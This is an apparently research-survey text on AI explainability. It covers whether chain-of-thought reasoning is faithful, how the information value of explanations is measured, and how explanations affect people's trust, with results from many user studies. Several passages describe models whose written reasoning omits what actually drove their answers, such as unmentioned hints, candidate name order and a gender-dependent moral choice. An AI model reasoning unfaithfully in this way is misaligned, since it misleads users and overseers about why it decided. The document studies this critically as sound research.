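Researchers can use circuit tracing to show that a particular reasoning trace is wrong, but ordinary users cannot use it to check the traces they read. In 2025, a person needed a few hours to understand the diagram it produced for a prompt of only tens of words, and reasoning traces can run to thousands of words.

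### Whether written reasoning is an explanation

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning often diverges from the computation behind an answer, so it is not enough by itself to make a model interpretable. The invented cosine is a clear example of this divergence. Training that rewards only correct final answers does not directly reward a model for describing its computation accurately. The written steps only need to help the model reach the answer, or at least not hinder it.

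Other researchers reply that the evidence comes mostly from questions the model could answer without written reasoning. When a hint gives away the answer, a model can ignore the question and use the hint without writing out any steps. Anthropic names this as a limitation of its own study and suggests that on harder tasks, a model may be unable to avoid mentioning its real reasoning. METR, an organization that tests AI models, takes a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its experiments suggest that written reasoning might contain enough information to be useful in practice.

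A network that can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in one go has to write down partial results and use them, so changing one of those results halfway through would probably change the final answer. Lanham and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning traces of earlier Claude models, cutting them short, inserting mistakes and rewording steps. According to Young's summary, how much the answer depended on the trace varied substantially from task to task.

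The reply is persuasive for long multiplication, but not for every question that people find hard. Anthropic found that traces mentioned hints less often when the questions were more difficult. This makes sense, because a hint gives away the answer to a hard question as easily as to an easy one. The reply therefore depends on whether the model could have reached the particular answer without writing anything, and a user can't tell that from the trace.

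A model's written reasoning may be incomplete even when the model needs it to reach an answer. In a long multiplication, the partial products show where the result came from, and nothing else is likely to have influenced it. But a model that recommends one job candidate over another may need to write out a long comparison and still favor the one whose name appeared first. The written reasoning would then include steps the model needed but omit the effect of name order, which the rejected candidate would most want to know about. The case for treating written reasoning as an explanation is therefore strongest in mathematics and programming, where people can check the answer in other ways, and weaker for decisions about people.

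One way to make sure that the written steps produce the answer is to run them as code. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a program, which a computer then runs to get the answer. Anyone who can read the code can retrace how the program reached the answer, as a doctor could with MYCIN's rules. But the translation itself remains opaque, and many questions can't be sensibly translated into code.

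### Steps that a reader can check

Users who can't tell whether a trace is faithful may still be able to tell whether it is sound. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls soundness validity and recommends that researchers focus on it when they want to know how well a model reasons. Checking validity might mean redoing the arithmetic, testing a solution against a puzzle's rules, or repeating the model's search. The explanation about carrying the 1 is valid but not faithful. Validity is close to what expert-system researchers called justification, and it is what users need if they only want to know whether the answer is right.

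Ordinary reasoning traces are difficult to check. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), many of the people who tried to find errors in traces described them as too long, repetitive and badly organized. They struggled to connect premises with conclusions when a trace branched off or went back to correct an earlier step, and some used a web browser or their own knowledge to check the reasoning.

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to make a model's written reasoning easier to check by changing its format. A prompt instructs the model to divide its solution into self-contained steps. Each step states its goal, premises and result, so a reader can check it without keeping the rest in mind. Clicking a premise highlights the earlier steps it came from. If a step is wrong, the reader can write a correction there, and the model keeps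 the earlier steps and redoes the later ones.

The format did not make the models worse at solving problems. On 1,319 school-level math word problems, the largest of three models got 95.9 percent right with the new format and 95.3 percent with ordinary step-by-step text. The smallest model improved from 36.7 to 48.7 percent. But the new solutions were more than three times as long, partly because every step had to repeat its context.

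Schröppel then recruited people online to check solutions by Llama 3.3, the largest model. Eighty participants remained after the exclusion of those who failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text from the page. Of these, 37 saw the new format and 43 saw ordinary text. Each person judged four solutions, two right and two wrong, and wrote corrections for any they thought were wrong.

| Measure | Checkable steps | Ordinary text | Statistically significant? |
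|---|---|---|---|
| **What participants reported (scale of 1 to 7)** | | | |
| Ease of use | 6.09 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Usefulness | 5.83 | 5.43 | Yes |
| Trust | 6.13 | 6.03 | No |
| **What participants achieved** | | | |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% | No |
| Wrong solutions put right, among people who spotted any | 36% | 60% | No |

Participants preferred the new format but performed worse with it on both measures. With so few people, these differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. Neither group was good at the task, since accepting every solution would have scored 50 percent.

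The last row of the table includes only participants who recognized at least one wrong solution, 13 of the 37 with the new format and 24 of the 43 with ordinary text. About two-thirds of the people given the new format's checkable steps therefore missed both mistakes. The difference between the groups may also be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the format helped people find errors.

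Schröppel suggests that the greater length may have canceled out the benefits of the structure. That is plausible, since other participants had complained about the length of ordinary traces. Repeating context in a step makes it easier to check by itself but gives the reader more text to get through. The participants were also members of the public with little at stake, so accountants or engineers checking work in their own field might do better.

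The new format does not address faithfulness, and Schröppel did not test for it. The model writes its goals, premises and results because it is prompted to, and it could write them even if it had reached its answer in some other way.

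## What makes an explanation informative?

An explanation is informative if it adds to what its user knows or improves what the user decides. Lipton compares a model to an adviser whose doctoral student asks where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student can't combine that advice with her own knowledge. But if the adviser adds that it prefers theoretical work, a student whose best results are experimental has a reason to submit elsewhere.

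An explanation can inform a decision without revealing how the model works. In one of Lipton's examples, a model that diagnoses tumors shows the doctor the earlier tumors most similar to the new one. A program finds them by comparing the values each tumor produces inside the network. The doctor can then look up what those tumors turned out to be.

Lipton is wary of explanations designed to satisfy people. According to the journalists and social scientists he cites, admissions decisions that universities credit to "leadership" or "originality" often hide racial or gender discrimination. A reader's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an explanation was informative. Researchers have instead measured whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do, how much information it adds about an answer, and how much it could improve a decision.

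### Predicting what the model will do

An explanation that reveals what a model responds to should help a reader predict the model's answers to new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with 32 undergraduates who had taken computer science or statistics. One model classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students never saw the models' calculations, unlike the people who ran simple models by hand.

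In one version of the test, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and then predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other version, they saw an input and the model's answer, and predicted its answer after part of the input changed. The model was wrong on half of the original inputs, so students couldn't do well in the first version just by giving the correct answers.

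Only two of the five explanation methods clearly helped. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points, from an average of about 71 percent. A method that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy on changed inputs by 9.53 points, from about 63 percent. Even these results are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made twenty overlapping comparisons, and about one in twenty would look significant by chance. They also had no group that repeated the test without explanations, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

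One method attributed a model's positive classification of a review to the word "bittersweet". The explanation did not indicate that the model would classify the review as negative when "teary" replaced that word. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they would get the next answer right.

Even when a language model explains itself in full sentences, the explanation may help people only a little. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up to a yes-or-no question. When they saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up. Some participants abandoned correct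 predictions because of explanations that were persuasive but irrelevant.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found larger gains, but with language models making the predictions. They asked 18 models to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain the answer. Five other language models then predicted the answer for a patient who differed in at most two respects. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

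gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or about 33 percent. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11 to 37 percent. But depending on the model, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, letting four men die rather than four women, and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

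Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gains fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, leaving about nine-tenths of the improvement. They interpret the difference as evidence that a model has information about itself that other models lack. That may be right, but the predictors apparently benefited mostly from a sensible account of the case, which another capable model could also give without access to the first one's workings.

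The result may not extend beyond such tidy cases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of mistakes and unusual behavior on open-ended prompts. Ordinary explanations from two Qwen models did not help five language models predict what the Qwen models would do. After training, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

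Language models can also do well on prediction tests for the wrong reason. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, language models predicted how a classifier would label texts, such as which profession it would assign to a biography. On several datasets, their predictions matched the classifier's labels more than 70 percent of the time with no information about the classifier except its task and possible labels. Replacing the labels with names like "Class 0" is one way to try to prevent this, but the explanation that then scored best revealed only that Class 0 meant "surgeon", and not how the classifier decides.

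### Measuring the information an explanation adds

An explanation that merely repeats the answer should count for nothing, and information theory offers a way to enforce this. It measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no answer with even odds has one bit of uncertainty, and an answer that is certain has none. In general, if the possible answers y have probabilities p(y), the uncertainty, or entropy, is

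H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The mutual information between an answer Y and an explanation R is the average amount by which knowing R reduces this uncertainty:

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

Suppose a reader starts with even odds between two answers and, after seeing any explanation, can identify the right one with 90 percent confidence. If that confidence is accurate, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the explanation supplied 0.53 bits. We can measure what an explanation R adds for someone who already has the input X by comparing the uncertainty about the answer given X with the uncertainty given both X and R.

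Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, turned this idea into a score for written explanations. One of their questions is where to keep mushrooms fresh, and the answer is the refrigerator. They first combine the question and answer into a plain sentence, "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." An explanation has to improve on this sentence, for instance by adding that cold slows spoilage. One language model estimates the probability of the answer from the plain sentence alone, and another estimates it from the sentence and the explanation together. The score is

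REV = log [p(answer | sentence and explanation) / p(answer | sentence)]

If the explanation raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, REV is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. An explanation that leaves the probability unchanged scores 0, and one that points to a different answer gets a negative score.

The plain sentence already contains the answer, so any explanation would usually tell an ideal reader little more about it. REV can still give a positive score because it measures V-information, the information that a particular kind of language model can extract. The score therefore depends on the model chosen as the reader. *RORA* (2024), a later measure, uses the same general framework.

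REV matched human judgment fairly well. On 230 commonsense questions, it ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as people who judged how much each explanation added. Its scores also matched people's judgments 80 percent of the time on whether explanations written by GPT-3 supported their answers. Two older measures, based on how often a model could predict the answer, gave high scores to the plain sentences.

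But REV does not measure whether an explanation is true. When Chen and colleagues applied it to the written reasoning of two models, LaMDA scored higher on average than GPT-3 (0.99 versus 0.92), although it answered fewer questions correctly (59 percent versus 77 percent). Each model's scores were similar for right and wrong answers. A model can give new and relevant reasons for a wrong answer, so Chen and colleagues recommend using REV alongside accuracy.

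### How much a decision could improve

Someone deciding whether to accept an answer needs information that separates right answers from wrong ones. Decision theory measures the value of such information by the improvement it allows:

value = average payoff of the best choices with the information − average payoff of the best choice without it

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the decision to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day loses 50 points, and being caught in the rain without one loses 100. If the chance of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home loses 100p points on average and taking it loses 50(1 − p), so taking it is better only when p is above one third. A forecast that sometimes raises the chance of rain from 10 percent to 30 percent, but never higher, contains information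 but has no value for this decision.

The same method works for explanations. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70 percent of the time. A user who can't judge the questions independently should accept every answer, which gives a score of 0.70. Now suppose the AI also explains its answers, and the explanation looks flawed for 60 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones. Out of 100 answers, the user would see:

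| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation looks sound | 63 | 12 |
| Explanation looks flawed | 7 | 18 |

The best strategy is to accept an answer when the explanation looks sound and choose the opposite answer when it looks flawed. This gives an accuracy of 0.63 + 0.18 = 0.81, so the explanations are worth 0.81 − 0.70 = 0.11. If the explanations looked equally good for right and wrong answers, every answer would still have a 70 percent chance of being right. The user should then accept every answer, and the explanations would be worth 0.

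Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an ideal user who could make full use of the model's input and prediction would gain nothing from an explanation computed from them. The explanation can select or rearrange that information, but it can't add to it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) had likewise described explanations as a "garbling" of the input and the AI's answer.

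The ideal user in this proof knows exactly how every combination of facts relates to the outcome, which no doctor does. An explanation can still help a real person notice something in the input that they would have missed. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend first working out how much the input could improve a decision, and then testing explanations. If even an ideal user would gain little from the input, an explanation of this kind is unlikely to help much.

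They applied this approach to a decision about whether a patient needs a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. Full use of the input would have raised the ideal user's score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter. The explanations by themselves raised it much less. Those that showed similar patients raised it more than LIME or SHAP, a related method that divides a prediction among the inputs. This gives some support to Lipton's suggestion about similar cases. But none of the explanations added much to the decisions that the researchers had inferred from radiologists' reports.

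Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed two experiments with real participants. In the first, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so something else must have produced that gain, perhaps closer reading. The improvement from an explanation therefore doesn't always measure the information in it. In the second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, which they could already do well. The explanations added almost no information beyond what their decisions already used, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

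Explanations may be more informative if they are designed around what people overlook. Guo, Wu and colleagues reason that any information people use should show up in their decisions. For example, if it rained more often on the colder days among those when people left their umbrellas at home, they could have done better by paying attention to the temperature. The researchers built a version of SHAP that highlights such neglected information. In an online experiment, people who saw it alongside ordinary SHAP reduced their errors more than people who saw only ordinary SHAP.

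### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the user can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall. Many other problems are slow to solve but quick to check, and an AI can help with them even if it is less accurate than the user.

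Most explanations in the research literature don't let users verify an AI's answer. A user can verify that Einstein was born in Ulm by reading a sentence the AI highlights in a trusted encyclopedia. But if the AI calls a movie review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the user still has to read the rest, which may end by calling the movie terrible. An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer. A user who notices the bad reason may reject the answer, or at best has to solve the problem from scratch.

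Fok and Weld list 29 experiments and ask whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer. The team failed to beat the better of the two in 21 of these, including the apartment price experiments. In the other three, the team beat both, but so did teams in which people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five experiments, the explanation let people verify the answer, and the team beat both the person and the AI.

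Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already known. The tasks also differed. Anyone can check the answer to a maze, but nobody can verify today whether a defendant will reoffend next year. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of a checkable explanation from the effect of a task whose answer is easy to check. Fok and Weld accept that for most tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify. They also limit their claim to individual decisions, and think that explanations of a model's reasoning may be useful for debugging or audits.

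Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without revealing the right answer, because it may help people make better use of what they already know. For example, a warning that a model is often unreliable doesn't verify any answer, but it might lead a doctor to rely more on her own examination. The explanations valued at 0.11 don't verify answers either. When one looks flawed, the AI is wrong 72 percent of the time, which justifies rejecting the answer but doesn't prove it wrong.

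The two positions are closer than they seem. Fok and Weld describe verification as a matter of degree, and an explanation that reveals most errors arguably provides some of it. They also use a stricter test of success. They count highlighting in fake reviews as a failure because the person and AI together did not beat the AI alone, while Guo and colleagues count the improvement over what people did without it. Guo and colleagues are right that verification isn't necessary in principle, but Fok and Weld offer the better practical guide for anyone who hopes that a person and an AI together will outperform either alone.

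A written justification doesn't necessarily help people check an answer, even in mathematics. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged whether a model's answers to competition problems were right. They were correct 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 percent when they also saw the model's justification. Language models that had to judge immediately improved from 55 to 85 percent with the justification. The same text was nearly useless to readers who could solve the problem, though it was informative for those who had not worked on it.

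Zhu and colleagues also scored justifications by how well they helped language models tell right answers from wrong ones, giving the two kinds of answers equal weight. A judge who accepts everything therefore scores 50 percent, however accurate the model is. More accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to detect. Making the justifications clearer or adding statements of confidence didn't help, but adding new information did, for example by comparing several solutions to the same math problem or checking facts against an outside source.

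### When the measures disagree

The same explanation can score well on one of the three measures and badly on another. Someone who has studied a model's explanations may be able to predict all its answers, including the wrong ones, without knowing which are wrong. They would get a perfect score on a prediction test but be no better at deciding when to accept an answer. The encyclopedia sentence about Ulm, by contrast, is enough to tell whether this answer is right but gives little help in predicting what the AI will answer to other questions.

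Information about whether an answer is right can also be useless for a decision. Suppose the explanations in the earlier example still look flawed for 60 percent of wrong answers, but now look flawed for 30 percent of right ones. They carry about 0.06 bits of information about whether the AI is right, compared with 0.19 bits before. But an answer with a flawed-looking explanation is now wrong only 46 percent of the time, so the user should still accept it. Rejecting every such answer would score 0.49 + 0.18 = 0.67, which is worse than ignoring the explanations, so their value for this decision is 0.

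That value would change if accepting a wrong answer were much worse than rejecting a right one, because a 46 percent chance of error would then be reason enough to reject. The value also depends on who is deciding. The bank's three-part loan formula has no value for a loan officer who already has the applicant's score and wants to know whether the applicant will repay, but it may be the most useful thing the bank could give the applicant, who has to decide what to change before applying again.

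## Do explanations make people trust AI systems when they should?

Explanations tend to make people accept more of an AI system's answers, including wrong ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer hard factual questions with help from a language model. Adding an explanation to the model's answer raised people's agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 78.2 percent, and with wrong answers from 78.2 to 82.8 percent. Adding links to sources raised agreement with right answers but lowered agreement with wrong ones.

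### What trust in a model can mean

Lipton distinguishes several senses of "trust". It may simply mean confidence that a model is accurate, in which case a good enough test score should be sufficient. It may also mean a feeling, since people can be more at ease with a model they understand even if the understanding serves no purpose. Or it may mean willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases a model gets right as well as how many.

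A program's accuracy isn't enough to determine whether a doctor should check its diagnoses. Suppose the program and the doctor each diagnose 90 of 100 patients correctly. If they misdiagnose the same 10 patients, the hospital loses no accuracy by letting the program decide alone. But if the doctor would have correctly diagnosed the 10 patients the program got wrong, having the doctor check its work could prevent those mistakes.

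People can also trust a model for one purpose and not for another. Lipton's example is a model that forecasts crime to help police decide where to send officers. Someone might trust its forecasts to be accurate, but not trust it to account for racial bias in the crime records or for the effects of over-policing some neighborhoods.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust relative to a particular task or standard, called a contract. The contract might be to give correct diagnoses, or to treat applicants of different races equally. A person trusts a system to keep a contract if they believe it can keep it and accept the risk that it won't. The system is trustworthy if it can in fact keep the contract. Trust is warranted only if it is caused by the system's trustworthiness, so that a change in what the system can do would change how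 much the person trusts it.

Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a program because it has an attractive interface. A developer with a large budget may well produce both a good interface and a good model, so the user may never be let down. But the trust is still unwarranted, because the user would still trust the program if the model got worse. They also cite a case in which an interface could make doctors more confident in a tool without making them significantly more accurate.

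An explanation can produce warranted trust if the user understands the model's real reasoning and that reasoning matches what the user already considers good reasoning. Someone who knows no medicine therefore can't gain this kind of trust from a short decision tree about a difficult medical question, however easy the tree is to follow. Nobody can gain it from an unfaithful explanation, which misrepresents the model's reasoning. People can also gain warranted trust from good evidence of how a system behaves, without seeing its reasoning.

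### Why more trust is the wrong goal

Explanations that increase trust are harmful if the system doesn't deserve it, although researchers often say that explanations should increase trust. People will misuse a system they trust too much and leave a useful one unused if they trust it too little. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that explanations should increase trust in trustworthy systems and distrust in untrustworthy ones. The review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) likewise reports that calibrating trust to what a system can do reduces the risk of both errors.

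But matching the overall level of trust to the overall level of reliability isn't enough. Suppose an AI is right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions, and a user accepts 70 percent of its answers, chosen at random. The user will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time, which is worse than accepting every answer. To beat 70 percent, the user has to accept the right answers more often than the wrong ones.

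Jacovi and colleagues describe how an explanation could help people trust a model when they should. For example, a credit model might be right about only 50 of 100 applicants, no better than a coin toss, but those 50 might include 45 of the 50 salaried applicants and only 5 of the 50 self-employed ones. If an explanation reveals this difference, a loan officer has good reason to follow the model for salaried applicants and ignore it for the others, even though the model is no more accurate than before.

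### What people report and what they do

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I trust the AI system's outputs". Reliance is behavior, which researchers measure by recording, for example, how often people accept a system's advice or how much of its text they leave unchanged.

Both measures can mislead. People may agree with a system because they had already reached the same answer, so some researchers collect people's own answers first, as in one of the apartment price experiments. According to Jacovi and colleagues, trust exists only where the user depends on the system and has something to lose, so a questionnaire that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task doesn't measure trust.

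People's behavior also may not match their attitude, because trust is only one influence on what they do. Someone with a deadline may use a draft they distrust, and an expert may ignore a system they trust because they already know the answer.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey et al., 2026) found such a gap among 26 NASA researchers. They edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration, and could ask the model questions as they worked. For one draft, they used an ordinary interface that linked the model's answers to passages in the papers. For the other, they used the PaperTrail interface, which splits each answer into claims and matches them with claims and evidence in the papers. It marks unsupported claims and shows what the answer left out.

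After using PaperTrail, participants reported less trust in the language model, an average of 3.68 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.22 for the ordinary interface (p = 0.015). The researchers measured reliance by how little of the draft people changed:

reliance = 1 − (number of words added, deleted or replaced / number of words in the longer version)

The count leaves out common words such as "the". Someone who replaces 50 of the 200 counted words in a draft scores 0.75, and someone who changes nothing scores 1. Average reliance was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary interface, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.313).

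Time pressure probably explains part of the gap. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per draft, the system responded slowly, and more than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use, so learning the interface may have taken time away from editing.

A study of 26 people could easily miss a moderate change in behavior, which weakens the evidence for a gap between reported trust and behavior. The measure also doesn't distinguish edits that correct a false claim from edits that only change the style. A person who checked every claim, found no mistakes and left the draft alone would score 1, the same as someone who never checked. The study therefore shows that reported trust can fall without a detectable change in editing, but it doesn't show that participants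 left errors in the text.

### What earlier studies found

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024, mainly on systems other than language models. It found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4 percent of the variation in trust (0.20 squared). Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract and weak in their results, but it is weak by the scale they use.

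The correlation doesn't measure whether explanations lead people to trust the right systems. A study in which explanations led people to trust a bad system would raise the correlation, even though that outcome is harmful, and one in which they helped people recognize a bad system would lower it. The correlation also doesn't establish that explanations cause trust, since people who already trust a system may be more inclined to call it explainable.

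The studies also provide little evidence about behavior, because 60 of them used questionnaires and the rest relied on methods such as interviews and observation. The results varied much more between studies than chance would produce, so the average may not describe any particular kind of explanation well.

The amount of information in an explanation can affect trust. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested three levels of transparency in a system that turned students' assessments of one another's work into grades. According to WARC, a marketing research service, the participants were 103 students on Coursera, an online course platform. Kizilcec found that students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. Giving them still more information reduced their trust again. Among students who got the grade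 they expected, trust did not vary with transparency.

This result is a useful warning against assuming that more transparency always produces more trust. But the groups must have been small, because the 103 students were divided among three levels of transparency and then by whether their grades had disappointed them. The experiment also measured whether an explanation reassured students, not whether the grades deserved their trust. If the extra information gave students good reason to doubt their grades, they were right to trust them less.

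The mere presence of an explanation may reassure people. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations, which are worded like reasons but contain no information. They found that these could lead people to report about as much trust as real explanations did. Such trust is unwarranted under Jacovi and colleagues' definition because the system's abilities did not cause it.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at people's decisions instead of their reported trust. They noted that earlier studies had credited explanations with improving people's accuracy, but used AI systems that were much more accurate than the people they advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, the AI alone 87.0 percent, and people with the AI's help 74.6 percent. When the AI is that much better, anything that persuades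 people to accept more of its advice will improve their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

Suppose an explanation for a yes-or-no question makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. If the AI is right 87 percent of the time, people's accuracy rises by 0.87 × 10 − 0.13 × 10 = 7.4 points. If the AI is right half the time, the gains and losses cancel out.

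Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as the participants. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't significantly improve their accuracy further. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out.

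In a pilot study with beer reviews, explaining only the AI's answer increased people's reliance on wrong answers more than highlighting evidence for both a positive and a negative verdict did. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing evidence for both verdicts encouraged people to consider alternatives. They then tried explaining both sides only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy over the other kinds of explanation.

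### Explanations written by language models

Language models usually give reasons without being asked, in fluent prose that may be easier to believe than highlighted words. Kim and colleagues tested such explanations using responses they had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Participants believed the responses came from a model called Theta. Each person answered eight questions, and Theta's answer was wrong on four of them.

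| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of participants' accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong. Its values are low because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, and the wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the right ones.

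Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by less than 5, so people did slightly better overall. But Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. These results suggest that the explanations persuaded people but helped them little, if at all, to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Sources worked better, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Sources may have helped partly because participants who clicked could find out that Theta was wrong. Forty-five people wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with a source. However, others said that the presence of links made an answer more credible, which would be dangerous with a model that cites irrelevant or invented sources.

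Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta said yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when it was consistent. But the contradictions came from particular questions, so people may also have doubted those answers for other reasons.

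In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people notice flaws in a model's written reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's reasoning and verdict on whether the behavior in it was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

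| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most participants caught contradictions and invented details but missed omissions. This is a serious weakness, because omissions were also the most common error in unedited reasoning from six models. Some participants may have thought a missing step was too obvious to need stating, so the low detection rate may not be entirely due to carelessness.

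Park and colleagues conclude that people trust a system when they agree with its verdict, regardless of flaws in its reasoning. Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82). But people who noticed a flaw reported less trust, averaging 1.99 compared with 3.12 among people who missed one. People seem to trust flawed reasoning mainly because they overlook the flaws, and less because they see them and don't care. They may overlook more in everyday use, because nobody asks them to look for an error before they decide.

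People were also less likely to report an error when the reasoning sounded confident. When it used phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5 percent of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0 percent for neutral wording and 50.4 percent for cautious wording. Reported trust hardly changed, so the effect would not have shown up in a trust questionnaire. These percentages appear to include responses to intact reasoning, so a confident tone may have led people to raise fewer false alarms as well as to miss real errors.

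### Reasoning traces and false trust

That experiment used reasoning written for the study. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used actual traces from DeepSeek's R1. They gave high school graduates math, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most couldn't solve the problems themselves.

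Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- The answer alone.
- The answer with R1's full reasoning trace.
- The answer with a summary of the trace, written by another model.
- The answer with an argument that it was right, also written afterward by another model.
- The answer with arguments for and against it, written in the same way.

Each participant saw eight problems, four that R1 had answered correctly and four that it had got wrong. Four of these eight were the same for everyone, and the rest were chosen at random from a larger set. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

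The main measure was false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| What people saw | All answers accepted | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
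| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The last column uses the figures in the paper's appendix, because some of those in its main text don't fit the acceptance rates.

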